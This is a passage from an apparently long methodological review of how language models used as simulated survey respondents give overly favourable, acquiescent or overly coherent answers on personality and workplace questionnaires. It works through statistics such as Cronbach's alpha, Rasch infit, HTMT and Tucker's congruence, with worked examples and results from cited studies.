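The researchers also tested whether acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, explained the shift. GPT-4's average shift was 1.22 human SDs with the standard questionnaire, 1.15 when they worded every item positively, and 0.54 when they reversed every item by adding negations. If a growing tendency to agree had been the whole explanation, reversing the items should have reversed the shift, but it only roughly halved it. If the effects of favourability and agreement add together, and the two reworded versions are exact opposites, then agreement pushes the two results in opposite directions by equal amounts, and averaging them leaves a favourable shift of about 0.85 human SDs. This estimate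 is rough because negated sentences are also harder to interpret, and misreading some of them would shrink the shift too.

These figures measure the change in score from one batch size to another, in units of the human SD, not the distance from a human average. Four of GPT-4's five scores from one-question batches were within 0.35 points of the midpoint, which may mean the model was answering noncommittally more than candidly. Human averages on some of these traits could well be closer to the scores from 20-question batches. For a study with personas, the experiment is mainly a reason to test more than one batch size and compare each version with the human data.

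These models are all obsolete now, and there appears to be no direct repeat of the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Salecha and colleagues found larger shifts in larger and more recent models, and Cadei and Internò (2025), in *The Narcissus Hypothesis*, looked for a similar trend over a longer period. They combined published Big Five results for 31 models released from 2020 to 2025 into a desirability score from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.047 a year, with models becoming more conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic.

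Cadei and Internò count extraversion as undesirable, whereas Salecha and colleagues and Okada and colleagues count it as desirable. The choice barely affects the trend, because the models' extraversion hardly changed over the period. Recalculating from the published trait trends with extraversion as desirable gives a rise of 0.042 a year. The choice matters much more for an individual model, where an extraversion score of 0.9 out of 1 would make the overall score 0.16 lower under Cadei and Internò's coding, equal to more than three years of the trend. A bigger weakness is that the results come from studies that used different tests and prompts, so changes in method could account for some of the rise. The analysis also lacks a human comparison.

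### Asking for a good impression

Psychologists who study faking often have people answer a questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. Okada and colleagues did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They mainly wanted to test a forced-choice questionnaire, but their results on ordinary rating scales are relevant here.

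They first drew 50 random Big Five profiles whose traits correlated as they do among people. They turned each profile into a written persona, using adjectives with qualifiers such as "extremely" or "a bit". Every model rated 60 statements as each persona, under both instructions, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). A statistical model then estimated each persona's five trait scores from the pattern of answers.

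For each model and trait, the researchers subtracted each persona's honest score from its good-impression score and reversed the sign for neuroticism. They then calculated a paired effect size:

*d*<sub>z</sub> = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

All nine models shifted in the favourable direction on all five traits, and each of the 45 shifts was statistically significant at the 1% level after correction for multiple testing. The effects were roughly as large as those found when researchers tell people to fake their answers, although the human figures come from a review of studies that used many different questionnaires.

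The experiment shows that models can pick out and give answers that look good when told to, but not that their ordinary answers are biased. Suppose models A and B play the same personas, and people who match those personas average 3.4. Model A averages 3.4 when told to be honest and 4.7 when told to impress, while model B averages 4.1 and 4.7. Model A has the larger shift, 1.3 points against 0.6, yet its honest answers match the human average and model B's are 0.7 points too high. A large shift might also be realistic, since people change their answers too when told to make a good impression.

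The honest answers alone don't show how far a model's answers lean towards the favourable end either. Okada and colleagues checked them by correlating the estimated trait scores with the profiles behind the personas. A correlation shows whether the personas come out in the right order, but it would stay the same if every persona's scores were shifted by the same amount in the favourable direction.

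The effect size also needs careful interpretation. *d*<sub>z</sub> is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so it depends on how uniformly the personas move as well as how far. If the personas rise by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 2. If they rise by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8, *d*<sub>z</sub> is 1. Using the human SD of 0.8 from the invented example, the first shift is 0.25 human SDs and the second is 1.00, so the smaller shift has the larger effect size.

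In real data too, a larger *d*<sub>z</sub> can go with a smaller shift. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field of each persona, from manager to non-manager or the reverse, and had the models answer again. GPT-5.5's answers moved by 0.50 human SDs on average, with a *d*<sub>z</sub> of 1.78. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers moved almost twice as far, by 0.98 human SDs, but their *d*<sub>z</sub> was slightly lower, at 1.66. Statistical significance has the same limitation, because with 50 personas a *d*<sub>z</sub> of about 0.6 is enough to pass the test that Okada and colleagues used, however few points the answers moved.

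The contrast is more useful if it includes a run with the instructions that the human sample received and if every shift is reported in human standard deviations. If the ordinary answers are already close to the good-impression answers, the model may be answering as if it had been told to make a good impression, or the scale may leave little room for more favourable answers. Comparing both sets of answers with the human average helps to distinguish these explanations.

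### Separating favourable answers from agreement

On a scale that has only forward-keyed items, acquiescence can look just like positivity bias. A scale with both kinds of item makes it possible to separate the trait from the tendency to agree. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out the calculation. They treat each raw answer as the sum of a trait level, a tendency to agree and random noise. Let *m* be the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait level and *b* the tendency to agree. The expected averages are then:

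- forward-keyed items: *F* = θ + *b*
- reverse-keyed items, before reverse scoring: *R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

Subtracting one from the other removes *b*, and adding them removes θ:

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose the motivation scale in the invented example has equal numbers of both kinds of item:

| | Forward-keyed (*F*) | Reverse-keyed (*R*) | Trait level (θ) | Agreement (*b*) |
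|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Simulated respondents | 4.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The gap would be 0.8 points on the forward-keyed items alone, and agreement accounts for 0.1 of that. The balanced scale removes this 0.1, leaving a gap of 0.7 points.

However, balanced items do not remove favourability. To look persistent, a respondent agrees with "I finish what I start" and disagrees with "I give up easily", as a persistent person would. The favourability therefore becomes part of the trait estimate θ, and only a comparison with people's answers can reveal it.

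Early chatbots agreed too readily with questionnaire items. In 2023 the workshop abstract *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reported that models often answered yes to both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted". *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) measured this tendency by subtracting the average scored answer to reverse-keyed items from the average scored answer to forward-keyed ones. On a 1 to 5 scale this difference equals *F* + *R* − 6, which is twice *b*. It was close to zero for people on average, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 therefore had a *b* of about 0.75, meaning they were too agreeable by that many points per item on average. GPT-4's difference was higher than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

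Meyer and colleagues tested a much larger group of 56 models, 46 of them open, on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. They correlated *F* and *R* across respondents. Differences in the trait push the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in agreement push them the same way, so their covariance is the variance of *b* minus the variance of θ. Depending on the trait, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from 0.61 to 0.81 among models. They estimated that response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people.

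In that study, some models agreed too much and others too little. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and their typical bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness was the same size as people's. Among the open models, larger models were about as biased as smaller ones.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured acquiescence in simulated samples on the two questionnaires in their survey that have both kinds of item. Averaged over 37 models, it was only 0.24 human SDs above the employees' level, but it ranged from 0.54 below for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people did. The average absolute difference from the human level was 0.36 human SDs.

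These results conflict less than they seem to. The models in the 2023 work were among the first widely used chatbots, and the 37 in the audit are up to three years newer. The 2023 figures are also in scale points, while the audit's are in human standard deviations. More importantly, Meyer and colleagues compared models answering as themselves. If those models have similar trait levels, even modest differences in how readily they agree with items will account for most of the variation between them. Personas, however, differ in ways that affect the content of the answers. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated samples, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was negative for all 31 models, with an average of −0.52. For GPT-5.4 mini it was only −0.08, so its answers to the two kinds of item were almost unrelated.

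A low average across other models therefore doesn't guarantee a low value for the model a study uses. Researchers can calculate *b* for both the simulated and human samples from any scale with forward- and reverse-keyed items. If the questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, they can run a balanced scale separately to get a rough idea of how readily the model agrees, leaving the questionnaire in the main comparison unchanged.

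### When the averages do not all point the same way

A simulated sample can be too favourable on one trait and too unfavourable on another. Ferreira and colleagues compared GPT-4o's simulated students with real Spanish students on four scales: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (impulsiveness and difficulty in following rules) and the Lie scale. Scores run from 0 to 6, and 6 on the Lie scale is the most virtuous. The table gives standard deviations in brackets, and a positive gap means the simulated students gave more favourable answers.

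| Scale | Real students | Simulated students | Gap in human SDs | Gap using pooled SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | −1.28 | −1.03 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | +0.56 | +0.59 |
| Lie | 2.71 (1.61) | 5.39 (0.60) | +1.66 | +2.21 |

The simulated students were less sociable and more anxious than the real ones, but also more rule-abiding and far more virtuous. These differences partly cancel, so the average gap across the four scales is only +0.13, which would suggest almost no bias. Researchers should therefore report each scale separately. Using the pooled standard deviation instead of the real students' also changes the results. It enlarges the gap on the Lie scale, where the simulated students were very alike, and shrinks it on extraversion, where they varied more than the real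 students did.

The low extraversion may have come from the personas, which GPT-4o also wrote, rather than from how it answered the questions. The results follow the students' fields of study closely. Simulated business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, while art and design students averaged 0.69 and came close to the maximum on neuroticism, at 5.86. If GPT-4o wrote too many shy characters, it could have answered accurately for each one and still produced a sample less extraverted than real students. The Lie scores are harder to explain this way because they were high in every field. They were also between 5.83 and 5.96 in the other five languages tested, although those languages had no matching human sample.

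Scores on this questionnaire are easy to misread because the Spanish version scores the Lie scale in reverse, so lower scores indicate less frank answers. The published averages are 3.29 for real students and 0.61 for simulated ones. Anyone who assumed the usual scoring would wrongly conclude that the simulated students were unusually frank.

In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, the models' average raw answer was 0.49 points lower than the employees', but this does not necessarily mean that it was less favourable. Suppose half of a questionnaire's items are flattering and half unflattering, and people average 3.8 on the flattering items and 2.4 on the unflattering ones, or 3.1 overall. A simulated sample that averages 3.9 and 1.5 has a lower overall average, 2.7, although its answers are more favourable on both kinds of item.

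Favourable answers probably do not explain the whole fall in the audit, though. Only about 18 of the 68 items are unflattering to agree with: the 13 reverse-keyed items and the five on counterproductive behaviour at work. To lower the overall average by 0.49 points on their own, those 18 would have to fall by about 1.85 points each. Such a large fall seems unlikely, because the models used the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than people did. The answers to flattering items probably fell as well, which could be due to the models' preference for the midpoint or to the instruction not to adjust for social desirability.

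Researchers sometimes infer positivity from the relations between answers instead of from their averages. When GPT-4o answered the Academic Motivation Scale as 2,000 invented students, a statistical model with the scale's usual seven subscales fitted the answers moderately well. Each item's loading in this model measures how closely its answers follow the subscale it belongs to. Most loadings were above 0.75, but those of two of the four amotivation items were only 0.35 and 0.32. Loadings do not measure how favourable the answers are, so these low values do not establish that GPT-4o leans too strongly towards motivated answers to play a student who has given up.

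A weak loading is poor evidence of a bias towards motivated answers. If nearly every simulated student rejected the two amotivation items, the answers would vary little, which could lower the loadings. But ambiguous wording could have the same effect, and one of the intrinsic motivation items also had a low loading, 0.42, which the bias does not obviously explain. GPT-4o also wrote the personas, so few of them may have described unmotivated students. The data include no human sample. To test for positivity bias, a researcher would give the same items to real students, build personas to match them, and compare the two groups' average answers on the amotivation subscale.

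## Measuring whether the answers agree with one another too well

Measuring excess coherence requires answers to individual items from both people and the model. Most studies report Cronbach's alpha, which measures only how well answers agree within a scale and can look normal even when a sample is badly wrong.

### How alpha works

Alpha compares how much the individual items vary with how much the total score varies. For a scale of *k* items:

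α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are unrelated, high and low answers tend to cancel out in the total. The variance of the total is then the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1.

If four items each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.40 on average, their variances add up to 4. The variance of the total also includes the correlation of each item with each of the other three, 12 terms in all, so it is 4 + 12 × 0.40 = 8.8. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/8.8) = 0.73. With an average correlation of 0.70, the variance of the total is 12.4 and alpha is 0.90.

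If people only reach 0.73 on those four items, a simulated sample that reaches 0.90 is less like them, not better.

On long scales, alpha hardly moves even when the correlations change a great deal. If the items have equal variances, a researcher can work back from alpha to the average correlation:

average correlation = α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α)

In the audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, the Lithuanian employees' answers to the 18-item scale of attitudes to change had an alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of 0.39 between items. An alpha of 0.98 would imply an average correlation of 0.73, so a rise of only 0.06 in alpha corresponds to a near doubling of the average correlation.

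This weakens the reliability part of the audit's similarity score, which is 1 minus the gap between the human and simulated alphas on that scale. A model whose respondents answered all 18 items in perfect agreement would have an alpha of 1 and still score 0.92. All 37 models scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so this part of the score could not have revealed excess coherence, however severe. Comparing average correlations avoids the problem.

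### Compressed spread does not raise alpha by itself

Simulated alphas were higher than human ones in 79% of the audit's combinations of model and subscale, with a median difference of 0.05. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė argue that the models' answers are more consistent "simply by virtue of being less variable", but that explanation can't be right as it stands.

Suppose every answer moves halfway towards the average for its item. Each item's standard deviation halves, so its variance falls to a quarter, and so does the variance of the total. In the four-item example, 4/8.8 becomes 1/2.2, which is the same ratio, so alpha stays at 0.73. Real questionnaires allow only whole-number answers, and rounding the new answers would add a little noise, which would normally lower alpha.

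What matters is which part of the variation shrinks. Think of each answer as the sum of a trait that all the items share and noise that belongs to one item. The noise includes slips, but also real quirks, such as those of a student who finishes everything except dull tasks. The correlation between two items is then the trait variance divided by the trait and noise variances together. The first row of the table stands for people, and the others for simulated samples that have lost different parts of the variation:

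| | Trait variance | Noise variance | Correlation between items | Alpha (four items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SD of trait and noise both halved | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SD of trait halved, same noise | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Same trait, SD of noise halved | 1 | 0.375 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

If simulated respondents had half the trait spread of people but the same noise from quirks and slips, alpha would drop from 0.73 to 0.40. A simulated sample with half the trait spread and an alpha of 0.73 has therefore lost three quarters of the noise variance too. A researcher who checked only alpha would wrongly conclude that the model had matched people.

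The median model in the audit roughly halved the standard deviation of an item across respondents, to 0.55 times the human value on the work performance questionnaire and 0.47 times on the work engagement scale. Suppose a model halves the item standard deviations on a six-item subscale, and alpha rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The trait variance has then fallen to about 30% of the human level and the noise variance to about 21%. Alpha is higher because the noise variance fell by a larger proportion.

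The standard error of measurement, which estimates how much of the spread in scale scores is noise, brings this loss into view:

standard error of measurement = SD of the scores × √(1 − α)

In the running example, people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the simulated scores 0.4. If the scale has four items and both alphas are 0.73, the standard error is 0.42 points for people and 0.21 for the simulated respondents. Even if the simulated scores were all noise, they would contain less noise than people's scores do, because their standard deviation of 0.4 is below the human standard error of 0.42.

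A good test has to allow for the upper limit of the scale. Simulated respondents who average 4.1 on a scale that stops at 5 have less room to vary upwards than people who average 3.4, and this alone removes some noise from their answers.

### A near-human alpha with the lowest answers missing

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, built such a test from a Korean national survey. In it, 6,245 adults rated how well they could do seven tasks on a computer and seven on a mobile device without help, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then answered as 1,300 personas that matched the Korean population in age, education, region and sex. Each request contained a single item.

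| | Computer: people | Computer: simulated | Mobile: people | Mobile: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Respondents who chose the lowest category every time | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

The first row does not show the differences in the other two. Among people aged 60 or over with at most primary schooling, 86% chose "not at all" for every computer task, but none of the matching personas did. The absence of these answers barely changed alpha because the two variance terms in its formula shrank by similar proportions. On the computer items, the summed item variances fell to 45% of the human level and the variance of the total to 41%. On the mobile items, both fell to 51%.

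To find out whether noise had gone missing as well, Song and Hong used a Rasch model. This places people and items on one scale, so that the chance of a higher answer depends on how far the person's skill exceeds the item's difficulty:

log odds of choosing an option over the one below it = skill − difficulty − threshold for that option

They estimated the difficulties and thresholds from the human answers and held them fixed. They then used this model to simulate a statistical baseline, which consisted of answers from simulated people whose skills had the same average and spread as the personas'. These people were as bunched together and as close to the top of the scale as the personas, but their answers had the noise that the human model predicts.

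| | Baseline | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Change in alpha, computer items | −0.055 | −0.021 |
| Change in alpha, mobile items | −0.056 | −0.001 |
| Lowest category, computer items | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Lowest category, mobile items | 3.9% | 0.3% |

The higher average and narrower spread account for most, but not all, of the missing low answers. They should also have lowered alpha more than they did, so the simulated answers were more consistent than human answers would be at the same average and spread.

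The infit statistic shows which items have this extra consistency. It divides the squared gaps between actual and expected answers by the squared gaps the Rasch model predicts. A value of 1 means the answers vary around their expected values as much as the model predicts, and a lower value means they vary less. People's infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 across the 14 items. The simulated answers had values between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of them, while Song and Hong's artificial answers averaged about 0.88.

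The two remaining items, both about scanning a device for malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78. The model's answers made this task look much harder, relative to the others, than people's answers do. So the model's answers were too predictable on most of the questionnaire and followed the wrong pattern on these two items.

Infit detects the excess consistency only if the item difficulties come from human data. When Song and Hong merged the two lowest response categories and fitted a new Rasch model to the simulated answers alone, the low infit values disappeared. The new difficulty estimates were further apart, which accounted for the extra consistency.

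Repeated runs gave more direct evidence. Song and Hong had 200 personas answer three times, and the variance in a persona's estimated skill between runs was only 34% to 38% of what the human model implies. Similarly, in the audit's repeated runs of "I don't like changes", the standard deviation of a persona's 20 answers averaged 0.21 points. The personas' average answers had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the real employees' single answers. Neither study has repeated human answers to the same items, so the human side of the comparison is an estimate.

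Almost none of the generated answers used the lowest option, which would have misled anyone developing the questionnaire. A developer would probably have merged that option with the next one and added harder items. The human data show that the questionnaire also needs easier computer items. Merging the two options in the human data would have raised the share of people with the lowest possible computer score from 14% to 26%.

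Song and Hong could not restore the low answers. Removing an instruction against stereotyping and reversing the order of the options left the lowest category at 0.4% or less. Adding facts about each persona's devices and internet use raised it only to about 1.3%. Even for the 25 personas described as not having used the internet for a month, the model chose "not at all" for 17% of the computer items, compared with 78% for people in the same position. The study covers one model and self-rated skills, so motivation scales may behave differently, but it shows that alpha can be high even when the answers have lost a lot of information.

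### When answers agree too little

Simulated answers can also be less coherent than people's. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained two small open models on answers from a European survey of values and an international survey of teachers. The models then simulated people from countries, or answers to questions, that were not in the training data.

When the models answered each question separately, their answers matched quite well how often people chose each option, but their alphas were off by 0.36 to 0.83 on average, depending on the survey and test. When the models could see their earlier answers, the error fell to between 0.08 and 0.13. Huang and colleagues report only the size of the errors, but the separate answers were almost certainly too weakly related, because they shared only a short description of the respondent, which leaves out most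 of what makes one person's answers related.

Song and Hong also sent each question separately, yet got an alpha of 0.94. Noise probably explains the difference from Huang and colleagues' result. Training on real answers made their models vary as much as people do on each question, so chance outweighed the little that the descriptions contributed. Song and Hong's model, gpt-oss-120b, had no such training and answered almost the same way each time, so whatever it inferred from a persona's age and schooling affected every item. A researcher therefore can't predict the direction of the error just from knowing that a model answered one item at a time.

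### Whether separate traits stay separate

Alpha doesn't measure the relations between scales. A first check on these is to calculate the correlation between every pair of items in both the human and simulated samples, then compare the two sets of correlations. The audit's 68 items make 2,278 pairs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the two sets correlated at 0.74 for the median model, and at 0.92 when the simulated answers were replaced with the real answers of the 100 people the models were imitating.

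Every model's answers showed the correct broad pattern, with items from the same subscale correlating most strongly, items from different subscales of one questionnaire less strongly, and items from different questionnaires least.

This comparison doesn't detect when all the correlations are too high by the same amount, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė acknowledge in their October follow-up. If three pairs of items correlate at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 among people and at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the simulated sample, the pattern matches perfectly although every correlation is 0.3 too high. The comparison also has to include the average size of the correlations.

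The follow-up also tested 14 "decision models", the new class that returns separate probabilities for each item. Of the 47 ordinary language models, 33 reproduced the pattern of correlations better than any decision model did. However, when averaged over respondents, the decision models' probabilities came much closer to how often people chose each option than the same models' rounded answers did. Again, accuracy on single items does not guarantee accurate correlations between them.

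Discriminant validity is the degree to which scales meant to measure different things give distinguishable scores. One common test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT:

HTMT = average correlation between items from different subscales / average correlation between items from the same subscale

With two subscales, the denominator of the ratio is the geometric mean of their averages. By convention, subscales with a ratio below 0.85 count as distinct.

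The ratio is useful because losing noise alone does not change it. Suppose that persistence and interest correlate at 0.6 among people, and that both subscales have the trait variance of 1 and noise variance of 1.5 used earlier. Items then correlate at 0.40 within a subscale and 0.24 between subscales, so the ratio is 0.60. If three quarters of the noise variance disappears, the correlations rise to 0.73 and 0.44, but the ratio is still 0.60. A higher ratio in simulated data therefore suggests that the traits are more strongly correlated than they are among people, which is a different fault from having too little noise in the answers.

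In the audit, the models' samples failed the test on an average of 67% of subscale pairs, compared with 33% (4 of 12) for the employees. Mistral Large 3 and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 11 of the 12 pairs. Only Qwen 3.5 397B matched the employees' rate.

Some subscales overlap in real employees' answers too, so a failed pair counts against a model only if people's answers pass on the same pair. The samples also differed in size, with about 100 simulated respondents per model and 263 people, and ratios from smaller samples fluctuate more around the cut-off. Chance is unlikely to have doubled the failure rate across 37 models, but it could reasonably explain one or two extra failures in a single model. Comparing the ratios themselves, pair by pair, would be more informative than counting failures.

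If many traits merge, the questionnaire starts to measure a single thing, such as being a good employee. A bifactor model can measure how far this has gone. It splits each item into a general factor that affects the whole questionnaire, a factor for the item's own subscale, and noise. An item's squared loading on a factor measures how much of its variance that factor accounts for, so the general factor's share is:

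share = sum of squared general loadings / (sum of squared general loadings + sum of squared subscale loadings)

If every item loads 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its subscale's factor, the general factor accounts for 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69 of the variance explained by the factors, which excludes noise.

On the work performance questionnaire, the general factor's share was 0.45 among the employees and averaged 0.58 across the models. On attitudes to change, the corresponding figures were 0.67 and 0.76. The increase was between 0.08 and 0.12 on all four questionnaires, so the models' answers still differed between subscales, but less than people's answers did. This agrees with the discriminant validity results, but the two findings aren't fully independent because both statistics come from the same correlations.

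### Whether the items group as they do for people

The general factor's share does not reveal whether the right items go together. For that, researchers extract factors from each sample and compare the loadings. Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ, makes this comparison for one factor with loadings *a* in the human sample and *b* in the simulated one:

φ = Σ*ab* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*b*²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is 1 if two factors' loadings are proportional. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 count as a fair match, and 0.95 or more means the factors are the same.

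These conventions are too generous when all the loadings are positive and similar in size. For example, four items might load 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a factor among people, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in a simulated sample. The order is reversed, yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74 = 0.94. Matching several factors at once makes chance agreement even more likely, because the researcher first pairs the factors that look most alike.

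Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė corrected for this with a permutation test. They shuffled the item labels on each model's loadings 500 times and recalculated φ after each shuffle. A model passed if its real φ was higher than about 95% of the shuffled values.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models that beat chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |
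| Change engagement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest average, but a value of 0.86 is not far above what shuffled labels give. Nemotron 3 Super scored 0.856, a fair match by the usual convention, but did not beat chance. The work performance result is far more convincing because every model for which the factor analysis reached a solution beat chance. The other seven models did not pass because the analysis reached no solution for them.

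MiniMax M3 had the highest similarity score of any model, but on change engagement, about 94% of the shuffles matched the human factors at least as well as its real loadings did. A high overall similarity score therefore does not guarantee that the items group correctly.

However, failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. If a questionnaire's subscales overlap heavily in people's answers, moving items between them changes little, so even a faithful sample could fail. The change engagement questionnaire is also the least established of the four. Testing one half of the human sample against the other would give a fair standard for the models.

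### Five models on a learning questionnaire

A June 2025 study by Vogelsmeier and colleagues combines several of these measurements on a questionnaire similar to the running example. They gave five models the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire, which has 44 items rated from 1 to 7. It covers intrinsic value (how interesting and important students find the class), self-efficacy (confidence in doing well), test anxiety, cognitive strategy use, and self-regulation. They asked each model to generate 1,000 students with invented names and backgrounds, and kept between 606 and 984 per model after removing faulty records.

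They also calculated how well each subscale's scores could be predicted from the other four. This measure, called explained variance, is 0 if the other scores don't help predict them and 1 if the prediction is perfect. The comparative fit index in the last column measures how well five factors, one per subscale, account for the correlations between items. Values above 0.90 count as acceptable.

| Model | Subscale means | Subscale SDs | Average explained variance | Comparative fit index |
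|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 3.50–5.55 | 1.59–1.85 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Large | 3.71–5.55 | 0.74–0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.31–5.10 | 0.84–1.54 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.50–5.92 | 0.68–1.11 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 3.73–6.07 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

Gemini's answers had the widest spread and were the most closely related to one another, while GPT-4o's had the narrowest spread and were the least closely related. If compressed spread caused excess coherence, this pattern would be reversed. GPT-4o's average explained variance is low mainly because of the test anxiety subscale, where it was 0.23, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 on the other four subscales.

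Vogelsmeier and colleagues consider the explained variance in the models' answers far higher than in real data, and warn that overly coherent answers can create an "illusion of validity". They had no human sample to compare with, so the size of the excess is unknown. In the questionnaire's original 1990 study, real students' scores for self-regulation and strategy use correlated at 0.83, so either score alone explained 69% of the variance in the other. In the models' answers, the four other subscales together explained between 75% (Llama) and 98% (Gemini) of the variance in self-regulation. Llama's figure could be realistic, but Gemini's looks too high for scores based on nine items each, because real answers contain more noise than 98% would allow.

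The paper also reports prediction errors of 0.27 to 0.54 and treats them as points on the 1 to 7 scale. Each squared error and its explained variance add up to 1, which shows that the errors are in standard deviations. They are therefore larger than they seem when compared with the full width of the scale.

Despite this coherence, the expected five factors fitted poorly in every sample. Merging self-regulation with strategy use, as some human studies support, did not help. The models' values on another measure of misfit, which should be below 0.05, ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Missing the cut-offs is not conclusive on its own, because good human data sometimes miss them too. Song and Hong's data from 6,245 adults had a value of 0.097 on this measure, even with the better of their two factor models.

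With Claude and Gemini, which produced the clearest factors, intrinsic value, strategy use and self-regulation largely merged into a single factor. Human studies have sometimes combined the last two, but not all three. With Gemini, self-efficacy and test anxiety also became opposite ends of one factor, as if a student could not be both confident and anxious.

Other relations had the wrong sign. According to the research that Vogelsmeier and colleagues review, anxious students should, if anything, use learning strategies a little less. In the answers from Mistral, Claude and Llama, test anxiety was associated with *more* strategy use once the other subscales were held constant. With GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, the reverse-keyed items also failed to group with the subscales they belong to. Mistral's subscales explained 85% of one another's variance on average, so its answers were very closely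 related overall, but not in the way that students' answers are.

### Correlations that vanish or change sign

In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared answers from 111 Italian university students on a Big Five questionnaire that has two items per trait with two samples of 150 from OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo. For one sample, they repeatedly told the model to answer as an Italian university student. For the other, they gave it personas with randomly chosen details such as age, field of study and housing.

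Repeating the same instruction produced very little variation, and adding personas restored only part of what was missing. Both simulated samples scored higher than the students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, but lower on conscientiousness.

Most of the correlations between traits were close to zero in the sample without personas, as expected given how little those respondents differed in their traits in the earlier table. The exception was the correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness, which was stronger than among the students. In the persona sample the traits were more closely related, but some correlations had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism. Across pairs of traits, the correlation between the human values and those from the sample without personas was 0.37, compared with 0.08 for the persona sample.

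Giving a model the same instruction repeatedly does not always weaken the correlations between traits. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports in its review that when Abdurahman and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 repeatedly on moral values, the correlations between moral domains were too strong. Researchers need to measure these correlations each time, because neither a narrow spread of answers nor the prompting method reliably predicts them.

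The Italian figures are imprecise, however. Five traits make only ten pairs, so 0.37 is compatible with values from about −0.3 to 0.8, and 0.08 with values from about −0.6 to 0.7. The human correlations have margins of error of nearly 0.2, and having only two items per trait makes each score very noisy. The changes of sign are a reason to distrust GPT-4-turbo's personas on this questionnaire, but establishing whether adding personas made the correlations less realistic would take more students and a longer questionnaire.

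## Finding out why the answers are favourable and tidy

Suppose the comparison with people is fair, and simulated respondents still average 4.1 on the motivation scale while people average 3.4. The right remedy then depends on the cause. Better personas won't help much if the cause is the model's training, and switching models won't help if the personas describe unusually motivated people. Several causes can also act at once, so the most informative experiments change one thing, such as a single line of the persona, and keep everything else the same.

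### Training on human preferences

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Then, in post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. People tend to like replies that are friendly, calm and considerate, and the model may show the same qualities when it fills in a personality scale. If so, a post-trained model should answer more favourably than its base model.

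*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six small open base models with their post-trained versions. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, with varied prompts and temperatures. The post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. They did not differ reliably from the base models in extraversion or conscientiousness, although both traits also have a favourable end.

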